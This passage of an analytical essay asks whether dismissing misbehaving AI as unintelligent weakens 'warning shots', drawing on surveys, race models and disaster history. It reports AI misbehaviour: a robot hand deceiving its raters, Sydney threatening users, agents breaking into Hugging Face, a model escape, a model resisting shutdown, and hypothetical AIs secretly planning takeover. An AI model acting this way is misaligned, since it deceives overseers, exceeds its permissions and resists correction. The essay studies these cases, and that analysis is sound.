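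President Trump went further the same month. According to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*, he wrote in a social media post that the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence was a hoax, and said he would not allow AI development to slow down. Calling the fear a hoax is an accusation of dishonesty rather than a claim that the machines are stupid, so a fair coder would put it with the marketing argument too.

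Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, calls the president's position "accelerationist", meaning it favours building AI as fast as possible. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains that position in terms of national security. If American leadership in AI is essential to the country's safety, slowing down looks dangerous. This is a critic's interpretation, but it fits what Sacks said in June. People who hold this view must think AI is very useful, though they could still think it is easy to control.

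### Britain, the European Union and Australia

All three signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which listed issues of control among the risks of frontier AI. They also nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote one of its forewords.

Bengio and colleagues describe AI's abilities in the report as "jagged", since leading systems answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. Capability denial starts from this kind of observation. But the report lists unreliability and loss of control as two risks from malfunctions, and does not use the first to dismiss the second. The report doesn't represent the governments' views, as their nominees gave only technical advice. Still, the governments helped set up the assessment, and it contradicts step 4.

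### Critics who think AI is overrated

Prominent sceptics might seem the likeliest people to argue that misbehaving AI is too stupid to be dangerous. Most of them believe something else.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), are among the harshest critics of claims about AI's abilities. Leach draws on their work and shares much of their outlook. She writes that language models only predict and never know anything, and that they sometimes get even simple questions wrong. That resembles step 3, although she argues mainly from how the models work and uses the mistakes as an illustration. She then lists harms that the industry's promises obscure, including discrimination, faulty output and environmental damage, and calls for stronger regulation. On this view, AI is dangerous partly because people trust it with work it can't do.

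A coder would have to decide what "harmless" means. Critics like these reject the idea that a stupid machine can't hurt anyone, but many would probably agree that it can't escape human control. They still don't reach step 5, because they want governments to act. However, they might well dismiss a particular report of a scheming model. A careful count would therefore record which kind of harm each speaker had in mind.

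Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Those technologies changed the world, so "normal" here doesn't mean weak or safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a member of the writing group. They may not agree with everything in the report, but they would have had little reason to take part if they thought AI too unintelligent to matter.

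Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is much less worried about catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues reconstruct the case he made on Fridman's podcast and compare him with the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, giving developers time to add safeguards. He argues that if an AI tries to manipulate people, their own AI assistants will block it, much as a filter blocks spam, and that nobody will keep a decisive lead because new ideas spread quickly through the industry. The defence against manipulation requires assistants at least as smart as the attacker, so it depends on AI becoming very capable. Yampolskiy replies in effect that countermeasures are no use if the first failure is fatal. The two largely agree about what AI can do now.

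Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, makes the argument about intentions at length in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026). He argues that intelligence is not a single measurable quantity, that self-improvement runs into limits, and that computers have no goals of their own. He calls it a "bug" when an AI does something other than what its user wanted. He still insists that AI can be dangerous, and wants independent experts to test and approve the most powerful systems.

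In the comments on Persuasion, a reader answered Kaplan by describing a calculator attached to a gun that fires whenever the result is 13. It would shoot anyone who enters 6 + 7, "even though the machine is an idiot in every way except for one." This is a good counterexample to the strong form of step 4, but it doesn't answer Kaplan, who had never said that an unintelligent machine was safe. In his replies, he agreed that AI systems were becoming more capable and denied only that they would therefore "rise up and take over".

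Policy writers have made a milder case against AI hype for years. O'Shaughnessy (2023) warned in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that too much attention to superintelligence could misdirect policymakers. This argument is about priorities and leaves open how much harm present systems can do.

### Is it an argument of the left?

Users scorned Newton on Bluesky, a network popular with the American left, and Mounk's leading example of an AI denialist writes for the *New Yorker*. Some left-wing critics have a political reason to distrust claims about what AI can do. Leach quotes Bender's view that "AI" is a marketing term that makes automation sound powerful and is "a way to dodge accountability". People who believe this can feel that they are advertising for a company when they admit that its model is capable.

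Left-wing politicians, by contrast, have often treated AI as dangerous. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, joined by the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. When Coxon resigned a few days later, Sanders said that the people building AI admit it "could threaten the future of humanity", according to the left-wing news site Common Dreams.

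Sanders distrusts AI companies as much as Bender does, but he takes their warnings as admissions that the technology is dangerous, while she takes them as marketing. *What Washington Says About AGI* found that interest in AGI did not split along party lines, and that most of the members of Congress who worried most about existential risk were Democrats. The charge that the left dismisses AI therefore fits some writers and social media users better than it does elected politicians.

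### Do people who rate AI as less able fear it less?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) has the most relevant data. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows the share who agreed with six of the statements and the average rating in each group.

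| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
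| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers had the most faith in existing methods and were the least likely to call the risks overstated. But their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of them came from an AI safety fellowship.

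The link looks weaker across individuals. Field found that people who thought AGI was too far away to worry about also tended to hold other sceptical beliefs, but that statement already includes the judgement that there is no need to worry. The statement about existing methods better measures how capable people think AI is, and it was not among the most strongly connected beliefs. Those were about whether AI will have its own drives, whether people can switch it off, and whether the risks are overstated. Fear seems to have depended more on views about goals and control than on views about ability.

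Many respondents were both sceptical and concerned. In the survey, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 50% must have agreed with the first statement but not the second. One respondent wrote that neural networks could never produce AGI, but that people could certainly use them where they don't belong, such as in direct control of a vehicle.

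Field stresses the role of knowledge, suggesting that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The influence could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read safety research. Familiarity with another term, "instrumental convergence", correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation.

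The survey is also small and old for this subject, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Even a strong link between low ratings of AI ability and low fear would not have proved capability denial, because someone who thinks powerful AI is decades away has a fairly good reason to worry less about it now, whether or not today's systems misbehave.

Pollsters have mostly asked the public about danger and policy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. It also cites polling published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI. In that polling, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's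 authors work for the institute, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the institute's finding.

Roussel and colleagues see these polls as part of a rise in perceived danger, but the polls asked different questions, so they can't establish a trend. Both also came before the Hugging Face break-in, so they can't measure its effect on opinion. Nor do they show whether the 57% who did not express concern about extinction thought AI was too stupid to cause it, thought it was too well controlled, or had no opinion. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people how capable they think AI is, how dangerous they think it is, and whether hearing that an AI had lied or cheated would make them more or less worried.

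## What the argument does to the hope of warning shots

Many people who worry about AI expect a small disaster to come before a large one, and hope it will frighten everyone into acting. This can only work if somebody catches the small disaster before it becomes a large one, and enough people believe it is a sign of greater danger. The argument that misbehaving AI is too unintelligent to be dangerous weakens that belief. It probably undermines the earliest warnings most, because early failures are the most likely to look stupid.

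### The worst planners may go first

The hope of warning shots is based on how hard it would be to plan a takeover of the world. An AI would have to predict how companies, armies and governments would respond, and even very intelligent people make foolish predictions about such things. If many AI systems wanted power, the first to try for it would probably be one that had badly overestimated its chances. It would fail publicly, and people would take precautions against its more careful successors.

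Suppose that 100 AI systems are secretly planning attacks, and that each attack needs ten years of preparation to succeed. Each system estimates how long it needs, and the estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The system with the lowest estimate attacks first, typically after only about five years. If there are just three systems, the first attack typically comes after more than eight years and is much more likely to succeed.

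The theory therefore works best when there are many systems that make different mistakes, since a thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake or all avoid it. And if AI improves so fast that a later, more competent model can prepare an attack in a few months, that model might act before the earlier ones have finished their plans.

Even if the AI that is worst at planning attacks first, it will probably also carry out its attack badly, and people may conclude that there was never any danger. Optimists about warning shots reply that a second and third attempt would follow, each a little more skilful, and that people would eventually understand the danger.

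Researchers who debate warning shots sometimes separate strong ones, in which an AI tries to take over and fails, from weak ones, in which an AI does something like embezzle money or lie to get out of a task. Almost everyone expects weak warnings to be more common, partly because a system that wanted to take over would have a reason to wait until it could win. Researchers disagree about whether weak warnings would make companies and governments much more careful or only slightly more careful.

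One early, weak warning came from a simulated robot hand that people were training to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This is a small example of an AI deceiving the people who rate it, but it is more funny than frightening.

### "A conclusion, not a fact or observation"

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern reflects on the reaction to Sydney and expects people to keep laughing at misbehaving AI. Gwern argues that there will be no warning shots, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Two people can watch the same chatbot threaten a user, and one may see a sign of future danger while the other sees a bug for Microsoft to fix. A promise to worry about AI after a warning shot is therefore circular, because people only call an event a warning shot if it worries them.

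Gwern then says that an early attempt at deception would seem amateurish and perhaps even adorable. Adults find it funny when a small child coldly threatens to kill them, because they know that almost all children grow up to be decent. Parents would find the threat chilling if their child might have the same self-control at 30, in a large, strong body. People have no comparable reason to expect AI systems to grow out of their bad behaviour.

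Familiarity further weakens the effect of warning shots. Microsoft kept adjusting its Sydney chatbot, users turned its outbursts into jokes and songs, and similar behaviour in later models was no longer news. People can even count the failures as evidence of safety. Gwern compares this to the Cold War, when nuclear weapons were nearly used several times. Some people take these near misses as proof that the danger was exaggerated, because no city was destroyed.

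Gwern is right that an event doesn't become a warning until somebody interprets it, but this is true of all evidence. People can avoid the circularity by saying in advance what would change their minds. OpenAI did something like this when it defined a "critical" level of hacking ability at which it would halt development.

The claim that early warnings will look amateurish is less secure. It depends partly on Gwern's narrow definition of a warning shot, which counts only events in which nothing bad happened. The broader definition includes any incident short of catastrophe, so a warning shot can do damage and involve a good deal of skill.

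### Caught in time, and believed

Gwern's argument suggests that a failure must be clumsy enough for people to catch but skilled enough for them to take seriously, and these requirements conflict. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work as AI passes through five levels of ability, with one dangerous attempt at each level. The chance of a useful warning is the chance that people catch the attempt in time, multiplied by the chance that they then believe it shows a real danger.

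| Level of ability | Caught in time | Believed | Useful warning | Believed, with capability denial | Useful warning, with capability denial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

Capability denial lowers the best chance of a useful warning from 25% to 12% and moves it from level three to level four. The delay matters because people miss half of the attempts at level three but four out of five at level four, where a missed attempt would also do more harm.

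If the five attempts are independent, the chance of at least one useful warning by the end of level three is 38% without capability denial and 14% with it. Over all five levels, the chances are 51% and 28%. Capability denial makes no difference at level five, because nobody could call a system at that level stupid, but by then people catch only one attempt in 20.

These results assume that skill makes an attempt harder to catch, which isn't always true. A system may be very good at hacking but careless about covering its tracks, or may not realise that it has anything to hide. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were highly skilled, but the company noticed them, and they did little damage because their goals were so limited. An attempt like this can be easy to catch and still be convincing as a warning.

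Testing a model thoroughly before release makes people more likely to catch a skilled attempt at misbehavior. Measuring its abilities separately makes a clumsy failure harder to dismiss, because observers who already know the system is capable can't attribute the failure to a lack of ability.

### Waiting for a disaster

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to hoping for warning shots. They think it is callous to look forward to an event in which people get hurt. They also think it won't work, because people would still need an explanation of what the disaster meant.

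Suppose an AI in charge of intensive-care equipment causes deaths in many hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a software update, and some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators identify the AI as the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. The public would recognise the danger sooner if somebody had already explained how an AI could do this. The campaigners conclude that people should explain it now, which they should do even if no warning shot is coming.

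This is mostly convincing, but expecting a warning shot can still change what people do. An advocate who expects a brief opportunity after a crisis would keep draft laws ready and might avoid alarming statements too early, so that they still have credibility when the crisis comes.

A more detailed version of the pessimistic case, from 2026, lists eight conditions that a warning shot must meet. The table applies them to the Hugging Face break-in, although some of the verdicts are debatable.

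| Condition | What it requires | Did the break-in meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | The event actually happens | Yes |
| Timeliness | It comes early enough for people to prevent something worse | Too early to tell |
| Visceral force | It makes a strong impression | Partly, because the story was vivid but nobody was hurt |
| Suddenness | People experience it as a single moment | Yes |
| Surprise | It goes beyond what the audience thought plausible | Yes for most people, less so for AI researchers |
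| Attribution | People see AI as the cause | Partly, because many blamed only OpenAI |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Partly, because some admired the models |
| An available response | Somebody has a workable policy ready | Partly |

The people who proposed these conditions also applied them to imagined disasters. They thought a pandemic would be terrifying, but that it might be impossible to prove AI had helped cause it. A striking military success for AI would be easier to attribute, but other countries would probably respond by investing more in AI. They concluded that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response.

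The condition about backlash shows another way capability denial could do harm. People who blame a disaster on an AI's stupidity may ask for smarter AI, as the public does in Bostrom's story. *Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical case in which a terrorist tricks an AI into helping to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then say that the trick worked only because the AI was too dumb to notice it, and that the solution is smarter AI. They could be right about that trick, but the smarter AI might bring other dangers.

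According to the same page, a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people stop it at the last moment. Any disaster that people survive is therefore likely to come from a much weaker system, and those who want to keep building superintelligence can say the disaster has nothing to do with what they are building.

### Would a race continue anyway?

Even a warning that everyone believed might change very little if companies or countries were racing each other. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who are each deciding whether to be the first to deploy an extremely powerful AI. The one that goes first can expect:

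Leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

The one that holds back can expect:

Follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the prize, π is the chance that the AI is safe, and S is the loser's share of the prize. D is the harm a catastrophe would do to each rival, and I is the leader's investment. Since a catastrophe would hurt both rivals equally, its expected harm, (1 − π)D, appears in both formulas and cancels out when a rival compares them. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, regardless of the size of the catastrophe.

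Suppose the prize is worth 3, the investment is 1, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe and a catastrophe is worth −10. Leading is worth 2.4 − 2 − 1 = −0.6 and holding back is worth −2, so leading is better by 1.4. If a warning shot convinces both rivals that a catastrophe is worth −20, the payoffs become −2.6 and −4, and leading is still better by 1.4.

A warning can even speed up the race if each rival believes that it is the more careful one, because greater fear of a catastrophe makes each more determined to keep the other from getting there first. Suppose each thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's has only 70%. The advantage of leading then rises from 2.4 to 3.4 if the harm from a catastrophe rises from 10 to 20.

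However, Tan treats a warning as information about how bad a catastrophe would be. People are more likely to learn from real incidents how probable a catastrophe is, and then the same formulas give a more hopeful result. If an incident lowered both rivals' estimate of the chance that AI is safe from 80% to 60%, the advantage of leading would fall from 1.4 to 0.8. If their estimate fell to 30%, the advantage would be slightly negative, and neither would want to go first.

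The model also assumes that if one rival holds back, the other will deploy its AI anyway, so holding back can never prevent a catastrophe. This assumption may be realistic for rivals who don't trust each other, but it largely determines the result. Tan cites an earlier model of the period before a race begins, in which the rivals can settle into cooperation if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of being first.

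Tan does think a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. Governments could require a developer to put down a large deposit before deploying its AI, and keep the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Or they could make the winner share the prize. To remove the problem completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each rival, which nobody could pay if the catastrophe were global ruin. A smaller deposit would still discourage recklessness.

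### What earlier disasters changed

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). He thought that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop separately, and that major policy change becomes possible when they come together. A crisis can help by drawing attention to a problem.

Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event was too broad, since it covered disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experiences. Birkland defines a potential focusing event more narrowly, as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can know in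 advance how much attention they will attract.

The Hugging Face break-in fits this definition quite well. It was sudden, it affected a particular company, and lawmakers learned of it when everyone else did, although OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

An event can fit the definition without changing anything. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also get a lot of attention but don't often lead to new laws, partly because each side uses them to promote its own view of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research that opportunities for change usually come after people have accumulated experience of a problem, rather than after a single event.

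The history of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 includes both a warning that people ignored and one that they acted on. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The plant was running at low power and nothing terrible happened. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox suggested giving customers clearer instructions. According to Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, a colleague replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out OK.

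Another engineer sent a stronger warning in February 1978. Thirteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that both the reactor's manufacturer and the federal regulator had disregarded several earlier warnings. The manufacturer had not told its customers that valves of this kind had already stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors.

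The accident had a large effect, even though it released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths. About 140,000 people left the area. By the end of the year the industry had founded an institute to inspect plants and set standards, and the regulator later reformed operator training and emergency planning. The reaction may have been strong partly because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. Many people already had a story that made sense of the event, which is the kind of preparation the campaigners for a pause recommend.

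The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way organisations get used to warnings. She was studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints, which wasn't supposed to happen. But the shuttles kept returning safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Gwern cites the same process as a reason to expect people to ignore AI's early failures.

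People at Babcock & Wilcox and NASA dismissed warnings about a valve and a rubber seal through a mistake closer to the near-miss reasoning that Dillon and Tinsley studied. These cases show that people can ignore repeated warnings without capability denial. With AI, the two kinds of reasoning can reinforce each other, since people can say both that nothing bad happened and that the system was too stupid to have done anything worse.

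COVID-19 shows that even a very large disaster may not lead to prevention. DeLeo and colleagues compared six disease outbreaks and found that COVID-19 had by far the greatest effect on how often such diseases came up in Congress and in the *New York Times*. Congress passed 11 laws about the pandemic by the autumn of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. These laws dealt with the immediate consequences, and none changed existing policies to prevent another pandemic. The study covered only the first months, when Congress had more urgent things to do.

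Later evidence is mixed. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, but the United States did not take part and the treaty has no direct means of enforcement. If Anyone Builds It objects that research to make viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted in August 2025, even though experts had not ruled out a laboratory accident as the cause of the pandemic. The pandemic killed millions of people but evidently did not produce agreement on what it was a warning about.

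### Why July 2026 got a response

The Hugging Face break-in counts as a warning shot because some people took it as evidence of a larger danger and acted on it. Senator Hawley, for example, cited recent warnings about existential risk from AI in support of his inquiry into the break-in (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). But the action has mostly been investigations, lawsuits and a partial pause at one company, and Congress has passed no law in response.

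*What Makes a Warning Shot?* acknowledges that the break-in made a very good story, but suggests that people took it seriously largely because OpenAI, and later Anthropic, said publicly that their incidents mattered. The essay concludes that people create warning shots by deciding which incidents to publicise and how to explain them.

The best evidence for this view is the contrast with the Mythos escape in April, which Anthropic barely publicised. But the cases differed in other ways. The July attack had an outside victim, and Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI took responsibility. OpenAI's model had also found and used a previously unknown security flaw, which the essay describes as new and noteworthy. So the companies' statements probably helped, but they can't be the whole explanation.

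People who see AI companies' disclosures as marketing will trust a dramatic announcement less because it comes from OpenAI. A company can also choose which incidents to emphasise and keep quiet about others. Independent investigators could help with both problems, as METR and Redwood Research did in August.

The events of July fit the hopeful theory fairly well. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they had misunderstood how their test was scored, and this foolish mistake gave people some useful information while doing moderate harm. But the agents weren't trying to take over anything, so the attack provides little evidence about whether a system that did want power would reveal itself too early.

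Gwern was right that people would draw different conclusions from the same event, but wrong, at least in this case, that the warning would look amateurish. Capability denial was probably so rare in the public reaction because of the skill involved. This fits the table, in which capability denial makes little difference to highly skilled attempts. Capability denial is more likely to have had an effect earlier, when systems like Sydney were easier to laugh at.

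Tan's model fits the first few weeks less well than it fits what happened next. OpenAI stopped some of its training, which a company that cared only about winning would not have done. But the pause was short, and although Altman and Amodei both said the industry should slow down, neither of their companies has stopped on its own.

The same pressure affected the Senate, where senators at a subcommittee hearing on 30 September disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted to hold developers to the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" when their systems cause damage. Tan recommends a similar private liability, but would make developers put up the money in advance. The day before the hearing, a legal group had sued OpenAI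 to stop the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

Research on focusing events explains another part of the response. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm explains that opportunities for new policy are short and hard to predict, and that the groups that shape the result have usually prepared proposals and made contacts beforehand. Members of the House announced the AI Kill Switch Act only two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so its sponsors had probably done much of the work already. That might also explain why the bill would not have covered the incident that prompted it. A proposal written before July would have dealt with the dangers its sponsors had in mind then, which may not have included an unreleased model escaping during a test.

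No single theory explains everything that happened, but the best fit is probably that a warning's effect depends on what people have prepared beforehand. Congress had a bill about emergency shutdowns, and the states had lawyers and existing laws on computer access and public nuisance, so people used those. Nobody had prepared an agreement that would let rival companies slow down together, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter could only ask for work on one to begin.

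### Could many small incidents teach more?

If single events rarely change policy and accumulated experience often does, a long series of modest incidents could be more useful than a catastrophe, and far fewer people would get hurt. Such a series may also better match how the danger would develop. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that people would lose control of AI "Gradually, and then suddenly", a phrase borrowed from Ernest Hemingway's description of bankruptcy.

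The history of nuclear power offers some support, because the response to Three Mile Island made it easier to respond to Chernobyl. Three Mile Island led to no international treaty, because the damage stayed within the United States and Americans could fix the problems themselves. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months, with the help of an existing international agency. The nuclear industry then founded a worldwide association modelled on the American institute it had set up after Three Mile Island.

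Small incidents could also add up. In the table, a single attempt at the lowest level of ability has only a 4.5% chance of giving a useful warning, but ten independent attempts have a 37% chance of giving at least one. With capability denial, the chance from ten attempts falls to 9%.

The incidents would not be independent, because a person who dismisses one clumsy failure as stupidity will probably dismiss the next nine for the same reason, and may have lost interest by the tenth. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that if AIs try a little harder to escape each time, each new attempt will seem like an old story until one succeeds. Vaughan's account of the shuttle gives the same warning.

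People may learn from repeated incidents if someone studies them together, and grow numb to them if no one does. The nuclear industry learned very little from nine stuck valves because the manufacturer hadn't told the plants that needed to know. Aviation does much better because officials investigate each crash in detail and airlines act on what they find. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that AI companies can do the same, since they can't trace a failure to its cause as NASA did after the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967. Instead, they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

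That fairly describes much of what companies do, but it is too pessimistic as a general rule. Google DeepMind found out why its model had resisted shutdown, and OpenAI traced part of the July attack to rewards in a particular training run. Both explanations suggested what to change, though neither was as precise as finding a faulty wire.

A public register of AI incidents would make it easier to study them together. To be useful as an early warning, it would have to include the failures that look silly, because many of the cases that people can still catch easily are of this kind.
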